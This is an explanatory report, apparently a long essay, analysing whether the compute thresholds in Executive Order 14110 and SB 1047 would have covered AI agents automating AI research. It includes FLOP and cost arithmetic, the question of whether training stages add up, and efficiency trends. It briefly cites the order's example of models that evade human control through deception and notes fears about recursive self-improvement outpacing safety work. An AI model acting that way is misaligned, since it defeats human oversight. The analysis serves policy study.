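# Would the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 have reached automated AI research?

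## What were the two measures, and what is automated AI research?

Executive Order 14110 and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) were two American attempts to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both used an amount of computing power, or "compute", to decide which systems the rules applied to. President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The California legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later and it never took effect. Since then, the leading AI companies have handed a large part of their research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both texts are specific enough that arithmetic can settle much of the question of whether their thresholds would have reached that work.

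### Models, training and operations

An AI model of the kind both measures targeted is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, code or images and produces an output. The output depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, and leading models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To set the weights, the developer's software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It does this repeatedly, often for weeks or months. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. A training run is any process that sets or changes a model's weights by exposing it to data or feedback.

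Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. A model performs inference whenever it answers a question in a chatbot or writes code as an agent. Fine-tuning means training a trained model further, usually on far less data than the original run used.

All of this comes down to arithmetic on numbers, and one arithmetic step is an operation. People in the field usually write FLOP, for "floating-point operation", meaning a step on numbers with a decimal point; both measures counted steps on whole numbers as well. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 500 billion weights and 34 trillion tokens of training data:

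6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the main threshold in both measures. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the rule counts only those weights. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, because the model computes only an output, not corrections to the weights.

The thresholds count training operations because a developer can estimate that number before starting. A regulator would rather single out models by what they can do, but nobody knows that for certain until after training. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow, relationships known as scaling laws. Lower error has tended to go with broader ability, so training compute became a rough stand-in for capability. As algorithmic efficiency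 rises, meaning that a given amount of training compute yields more capability, a model can reach the same level with fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold.

### The order and the bill

Most of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with subjects other than compute, including workers, privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. The compute thresholds are in section 4.2, where Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.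 Companies and others that acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it. The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, which gives a president powers over industry for national defense.

Section 4.2 required model developers to report information to the government, but they did not need permission to train a model. The compute thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked the Biden order along with 77 other executive actions.

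California's bill would have gone further than the order's call for disclosure by setting a standard of conduct. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) began from the worry that future AI, without proper human control, could help create weapons of mass destruction or new means of cyberattack. It would have applied to anyone who initially trained a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds (a "covered model") or did sufficiently large fine-tuning of an existing one. These developers would have had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, pay for a yearly outside audit, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties.

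In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous or more so.

These are the main triggers, a trigger being the test that brings a model or a cluster under the rules:

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
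| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | No separate trigger |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model | No separate trigger | At least 3 × 10^25 further operations and a cost above $10 million |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second |

The last row gives a rate, and the rows above it give totals. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters operate well below their maximum, so the same run would take them longer.

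Both measures let officials change the thresholds for models. Under SB 1047, however, a state agency could have replaced the compute thresholds only from January 2027. If Newsom had signed the bill, the figures in its column would therefore still apply in December 2026, except that the dollar amounts would be adjusted for inflation.

Neither measure's model trigger depended on what a company used its model for. That mattered little in 2023, when companies used their models mainly to answer customers.

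### AI agents as researchers

Automated AI research means AI agents doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as writing code, running experiments, and designing training methods. By late 2026, much of this work was routine at the largest companies.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. Claude also does work other than writing code. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at the company, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed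 a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two or three days.

Agents have also run a research project more or less from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly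 to models of the size Anthropic uses in production.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August. In May, the agents' total running time was still below the total for people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing supply also grew a lot over that period, which may explain some of the rise.

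Agents do much less of the deciding. OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and by August technical help and the monitoring of runs had also grown notably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Later figures from the company, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are just as uneven. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

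How much all this speeds up AI development is harder to say. Both companies admit that lines of code and numbers of experiments are hard to interpret, though easy to count. The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent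 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Part of the speedup appears only in models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times rose to about 1.9 when it included recent models released only inside Anthropic. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model within the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale may not cover internal use at all.

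The companies also have a further goal, which they call recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) defines this as AI models designing and building the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. It reports that many safety experts fear this because work on keeping AI in line with human intentions might not keep up with the growth in capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach it safely.

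### Where the computing goes

Suppose a company uses an agent to help build its next model. The first computing involved is what trained the agent, including any reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. This is enormously expensive, and most of it may have been done months before the agent does any research.

The company then runs the agent, perhaps in thousands of copies at once. This is inference, so the company's computing costs can grow each day the research continues, but the agent's weights don't change.

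The agents run experiments, in which they might train a small model with a new method, compare it with one trained with the old method, then discard both and try again. The computing used for this is called research compute, which excludes the final training run of a released model and serving customers. A single experiment can fall far below the thresholds. The whole April 2026 project cost about $18,000, while SB 1047's main trigger started at $100 million for one model.

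If the work goes well, it produces a successor model. The company may train the successor from scratch with the methods that the agents found, or it may use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", often with a fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. With distillation, some of the successor's ability comes from operations used to train a different model.

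All of this work runs on computers, and the same cluster can train the agent, run it, host its experiments and train its successor. The cluster's capacity in operations per second is the same for each of these tasks.

For any of this computing, the questions are whether it meets a trigger, what duty follows if it does, and whether that duty concerns using the model for research. An agent trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, would easily have met the order's trigger, and its developer would have owed the government reports on the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Meeting the trigger does not settle whether those reports would have had to mention that the model was being used to design its successor. An agent trained with half the threshold amount of computing might do the same research equally well, but its developer would have owed no report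 on that model.

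## Which computing counts towards the thresholds?

To compare a model with the 10^26 threshold, a developer must first decide which operations to count. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and code, counts under both measures. But an agent good enough to do research has also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its developer may later train the same weights further to make the next version. Neither measure had an explicit rule for adding these stages together. SB 1047 also had a cost test, which some models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not have met.

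### The order's definition and its interim threshold

Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label the data. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model that meets these criteria counts even if its developer has tried to block users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

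That definition contains no operation count. Section 4.2(b) set the thresholds of 10^26 operations, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the "technical conditions" for reporting.

It is unclear whether a model above the threshold also had to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Section 4.2(b) refers to "any model" above the threshold, so perhaps crossing 10^26 was enough. But section 4.2(a) put the reporting duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", so perhaps a model outside the definition was exempt however much compute its training used. This probably doesn't matter for research agents. A general-purpose agent with hundreds of billions of parameters is broad and large enough for the definition, and one that writes software very well is likely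 to be good at finding vulnerabilities in it, which is among the order's examples of a serious risk. Speeding up AI research is not among those examples, but the words "such as by" introduce them, so the list was not complete.

The Secretary of Commerce had a lot of freedom to change the trigger. The order required regular updates to the technical conditions, which did not have to be operation counts. In principle, the Commerce Department could have asked for reports on any model that reached a certain score on a test of AI research. The department only got as far as a proposal, which kept the order's operation count.

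### The rule that Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published that proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. BIS had already sent a mandatory survey that January to the companies it knew to be developing such models. The proposed rule would have required American companies and individuals to notify BIS every quarter if they were conducting "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start one within six months.

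BIS defined training, or a training run, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It gave examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning, the latter being reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The examples were not meant to be complete, so reinforcement learning on programming tasks scored by software would surely have counted too. Separate export-control guidance from BIS describes training as feeding a model large quantities of data while algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance, which is a fair description of reinforcement learning.

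Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which a chip can do in one step. Under a note in BIS's proposed rule, each such step would have counted as two operations, so a developer could not have halved its total by counting it as one. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token already counts this way.

BIS did not settle whether a developer should add one run to another. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model has received 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training, but neither stage reaches 10^26. The company has to notify BIS if the "process" in BIS's definition is everything from the first random weights to the finished agent, but not if each stage is a separate process. The order had set its threshold for a model, which at least suggests counting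 everything that went into that model. BIS set the threshold for a run instead, which made it easier to argue for counting each stage separately.

BIS left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule, so only the order's interim threshold ever applied.

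### Do the stages add up under the order?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concluded that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. They worried that a developer with a model below the threshold might build a stronger one without ever reporting it. Training the stronger model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but the developer could instead continue training the old model on general data, using an amount of computing that is also below the threshold.

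The order's wording favors adding the stages together. Its threshold applies to a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a finished model's weights are the product of every stage of its training. Counting each stage separately would also produce odd results, because engineers often stop and restart a long training job to fix a fault or change the data. If every restart began a new count, a developer could stay below 10^26 no matter how much computing the whole job used. A developer might reply that a pause in one planned run is different from a new round of training a year later, which produces a new model with a new name. The order doesn't settle this, because its definition of an AI model contains no test for when one model becomes another.

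A different BIS rule offers some evidence of how the agency thought about this. On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump revoked the order, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights). According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the count included any later training, such as fine-tuning. It excluded collecting and curating the input data, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

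The export rule also had an allowance for closed models built from published weights, but lawyers' summaries disagree about its size. WilmerHale puts it at 10^25 operations of additional training or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts it at 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%. The copy of the rule in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also has a 25% figure in a separate condition, which limited how much approved data center operators could fine-tune a controlled model outside a list of allied countries.

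Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS later announced it would rescind the export rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule is weak evidence of whether the order counted later training, and it supports both answers. BIS, which was in charge of the order's reports, evidently saw later training as part of a model's total. But it also knew how to write that into a rule, and it had not done so in its proposal four months earlier.

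Other laws avoid the problem with clearer wording. The European Union's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and Pistillo and Villalobos point out that one of its recitals lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data made by a model). SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

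### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

Pistillo and Villalobos derived the figure from DeepMind's 2022 work on scaling laws. In that data, a model's prediction error varies by about 1% for no particular reason, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be confident that it is real. Error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.15. To reduce it by 2%, a developer therefore has to multiply the compute by:

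0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

Under this proposal, the company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have to report. Its reinforcement learning counts because it used 50% as many operations as pre-training, which makes the total 1.2 × 10^26. A company that used 9 × 10^25 for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would not have to report, even though it used 1.02 × 10^26 in all, because its reinforcement learning used only about 13% as many operations as pre-training and so would not count.

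The proposal is less convincing for reinforcement learning than for ordinary continued training. The 15% figure is about general prediction error, but developers use reinforcement learning to make a model succeed at particular kinds of task. An agent could become a much better programmer without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions and cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

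Even a full cumulative count would miss some strong models. In model expansion, a developer adds weights to a trained model and then continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With a 20% saving, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch takes 9.6 × 10^25 in total, which is below the 10^26 threshold even with every stage counted.

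### SB 1047's two triggers

The bill that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for newly trained models, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a model that is already covered. A model with less fine-tuning could still be a "covered model derivative", which is a separate category.

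Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that would also have covered any model trained with enough computing to be reasonably expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for rising algorithmic efficiency, but the final bill set its thresholds only in operations and dollars.

Reinforcement learning almost certainly counts as fine-tuning under the bill, which defines the term as adjusting a covered model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". The model's attempts at each task and their scores are data it has not trained on before, even though the model produces the attempts itself.

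It is harder to say how much of the computing counts, because part of it goes into generating the attempts and only part into updating the weights. Suppose a covered model uses 2 × 10^11 weights for each token and generates 5 × 10^13 tokens of attempts, and the developer trains on a fifth of them:

Generating the attempts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 operations

Updating the weights: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

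The attempts and updates together total 3.2 × 10^25, just over the fine-tuning trigger. The updates alone come to 1.2 × 10^25, well below it. Counting both seems more faithful to the bill, because it refers to the computing power used in fine-tuning and the updates could not happen without the attempts. But a developer close to the threshold would have had a good reason to argue for counting only the updates.

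### The cost test

SB 1047 measures the cost of training by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assesses it, rather than by what the developer actually spends. A company that owns its chips therefore has to work out what renting the same computing would have cost. Salaries and data don't count towards the cost.

Take the H100, a Nvidia chip that was standard for large training runs in 2024. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers that each take up 16 binary digits). If a run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take:

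10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $139 million, so the model is covered.

The same chip is about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. If the developer can do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% of peak speed, it needs only about 35 million chip-hours, costing about $69 million. Neither the order nor SB 1047 gives less weight to less precise operations, so the run still has 10^26 operations. A run slightly above 10^26 would meet the order's trigger but cost too little to meet SB 1047's main trigger.

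| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | $35 million |
| $2 | $139 million | $69 million |
| $3 | $208 million | $104 million |

The doubling in speed is optimistic, since developers usually keep some calculations in higher precision. But at $2 an hour, even a 1.4-times speedup would bring the cost below $100 million. The price matters just as much. For the 8-bit run, a developer would be outside the bill if it assessed the average price at $2.50 an hour, but inside if it assessed it at $3. The bill does not specify which chips to average over, or whether to use the hourly rental price or the lower price of a long contract.

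When the legislature was writing the bill, $100 million and 10^26 operations were roughly the same threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of around $100 million for a run of that size. Rahman, Owen and You, in *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, put the cost of 10^23 operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which would make 10^26 cost hundreds of millions. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, and the bill would have widened the gap between the two thresholds by raising the dollar figure each year with inflation. At $2 an hour in 8-bit arithmetic, the real threshold would have been the 1.44 × 10^26 operations that $100 million buys.

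California's Government Operations Agency could not have fixed this, because it had no power to change the dollar amounts. It was to reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, taking into account the computing used for models that had proved dangerous and any similar thresholds in federal law. In the 8-bit example, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have covered any more models, because a model below 1.44 × 10^26 operations would still cost too little.

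The cost condition matters much less for fine-tuning because, on the same assumptions, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $21 million in 8-bit, both well above the required $10 million.

### Heavy fine-tuning of an uncovered model

The fine-tuning trigger applies only if the starting model is already covered. The model in the earlier example used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The second stage exceeds 3 × 10^25, but the fine-tuning trigger does not apply because the starting model is below 10^26. The model is covered only if both stages count together towards the main trigger.

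Pistillo and Villalobos think that the bill's main trigger does not count every stage of training, and the structure of the bill gives them some support. If every stage counted, a covered model given even a little more training would have a total above 10^26 and would automatically be a new covered model. The separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for further training would then have no purpose, and courts try not to read a law in a way that makes part of it useless. Counting every stage would also cause a timing problem, because many of the duties apply before a developer begins "to initially train a covered model", and a company that decides on a second round of training a year later can't go back and do them.

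The bill's definition of fine-tuning suggests the opposite, because under it only a covered model or a derivative of one can be fine-tuned. Further training of an uncovered model is therefore not fine-tuning, and is most naturally called training, which the main trigger counts. The 3 × 10^25 figure would still have a purpose under this reading, but would govern only further training of covered models. Section 7 also requires courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. If a company plans pre-training and reinforcement learning as parts of one project, adding up their compute seems the better reading, but a court could have ruled either way.

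The choice has large effects when combined with the cost test. These examples all assume H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of maximum speed:

| Training | Total cost | Order's trigger | SB 1047, stages separate | SB 1047, stages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25, then 4 × 10^25 (16-bit) | $167 million | Met only if stages add up | Not covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26, then 4 × 10^25 (16-bit) | $222 million | Met | Covered | Covered |
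| 1.2 × 10^26, then 4 × 10^25 (8-bit) | $111 million | Met | Not covered | Covered |

In the last row, the starting model was trained with more than 10^26 operations but cost only $83 million to train, so it is not a covered model. If the stages are separate, the developer could then run many rounds of reinforcement learning without any of it counting as fine-tuning under the bill.

Adding up compute across training stages is hardest to justify when two companies are involved. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and adds 5 × 10^25. Neither company did enough training on its own to count as a developer under the main trigger, and the fine-tuning trigger doesn't apply because the starting model was not covered. The result could be a covered model with no developer to carry out the bill's safety duties.

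## Were the models now doing AI research trained above the threshold?

Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Anthropic and other companies still keep the totals for their strongest research agents secret, and outsiders' guesses have been inaccurate.

### Anthropic's figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the year's Claude models had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder and the company's chief architect, posted the same on X that day. Many of the models had used considerably less, and public estimates had typically been too high.

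A Claude model below 10^26 would have met neither measure's main trigger, nor SB 1047's trigger for fine-tuning.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, which is all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. For these models, it doesn't matter whether the law adds the stages together, because even the sum is below the threshold. Some doubt remains about reinforcement learning, because the clarification, as backslashN relays it, does not separate the computing that generates a model's attempts from the computing that updates its weights.

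Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. The forum member Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that training the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 operations, and that training Opus 5.5 probably did. He thought the models below that threshold probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. He now guesses half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which is about half as fast. Together these changes cut the total to a quarter:

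(3 × 10^26) ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10^25 operations

If Anthropic had trained in 8-bit arithmetic on the smaller number of chips, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the company would have had to report to the government. On Nesov's guesses, whether these models meet the order's threshold depends only on the number format.

The disclosure also covered only "most Claude models released this year", while some of the agents doing Anthropic's research are not available to the public. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to a Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model, the strongest that Anthropic has deployed internally, scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the best released model,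 scored 179.4. The disclosure therefore leaves out the model that a regulator interested in automated research would most want to know about.

### Estimates for OpenAI, Google and xAI

Outsiders estimate training compute from the size of a model and its training data, from the hardware a company had, or, failing that, from how well the model performs. These are estimates from Epoch AI, with the dates when the companies released the models:

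| Model | Company | Release | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 |

Of the models now doing AI research, only Grok 4 was trained above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI called Grok 4's training run the largest known. It considered the model's predecessor, Grok 3, the first above the threshold, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

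All of these models are too old to be the leading research agents of late 2026. Epoch AI also labels its OpenAI and Google figures as low-precision. It inferred the Gemini figure from benchmark scores, and it judged that GPT-4.1 exceeded 10^25 partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. This kind of inference assumes that a better model took more compute to train, which Anthropic's disclosure gives good reason to doubt.

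Expectations for the newest models were much higher. On November 30, 2026, four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Extrapolation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo, three more years of that growth would give:

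(2.2 × 10^25) × 5^3 ≈ 2.8 × 10^27 operations

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a twenty-seventh of the compute the trend predicted, though some other company's models may well follow the trend.

Forecasters had instead worried that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected such thresholds to capture a fast-growing number of models by 2028, and Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to handle the growing number or keep raising the thresholds.

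### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan explains the low totals by arguing that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how to measure such an improvement. Researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, then draw a line for each method, plotting capability against training compute. If the new method is better, its line lies to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. If the old method needs 10^25 operations to reach some level and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is fourfold.

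No outsider can retrain a company's models with older methods, so estimates for the whole field compare models from different years. This needs a common scale of capability, since the tests of 2020 are too easy for a model of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

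score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

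On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. On an illustrative benchmark with α = 3, if this year's best model scores 50%, next year's best would score σ(3 × 0.55), or about 84%. Some of the yearly gain comes from larger training runs, and the rest comes from algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

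That number is quite uncertain. It depends on measuring capability as a single quantity, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. It also depends on training-compute figures, which are often guesses for closed models. If those guesses are too high for recent models, as Anthropic says they were for its own, an estimate based on them will understate the improvement.

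Other methods give very different rates. Anson Ho and other colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concerned pre-training, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It was measuring catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because the later developer can learn from the earlier model's outputs.

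Reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of the difference between the older estimate and the newer ones. Pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning, was almost the same for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and OpenAI has not published o3's total, so these scores don't prove that o3 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. They do show that pretraining compute alone is a poor measure of a model's ability.

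### Gains that appear only at large scale

The compute efficiency gain from a technique can depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a technique in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tested it only in small runs would have little reason to adopt it.

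Much of the progress seems to have happened this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many innovations experimentally and found that most gave small gains that did not depend on scale. When it extrapolated to large runs, two changes accounted for 91% of the total efficiency gain. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022. A newer example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on limited hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

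So a yearly rate measured on large models may not hold for small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a more extreme hypothetical in which one algorithm doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

### How far the threshold has eroded

The order's threshold stood at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for the same capability three years later is:

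10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

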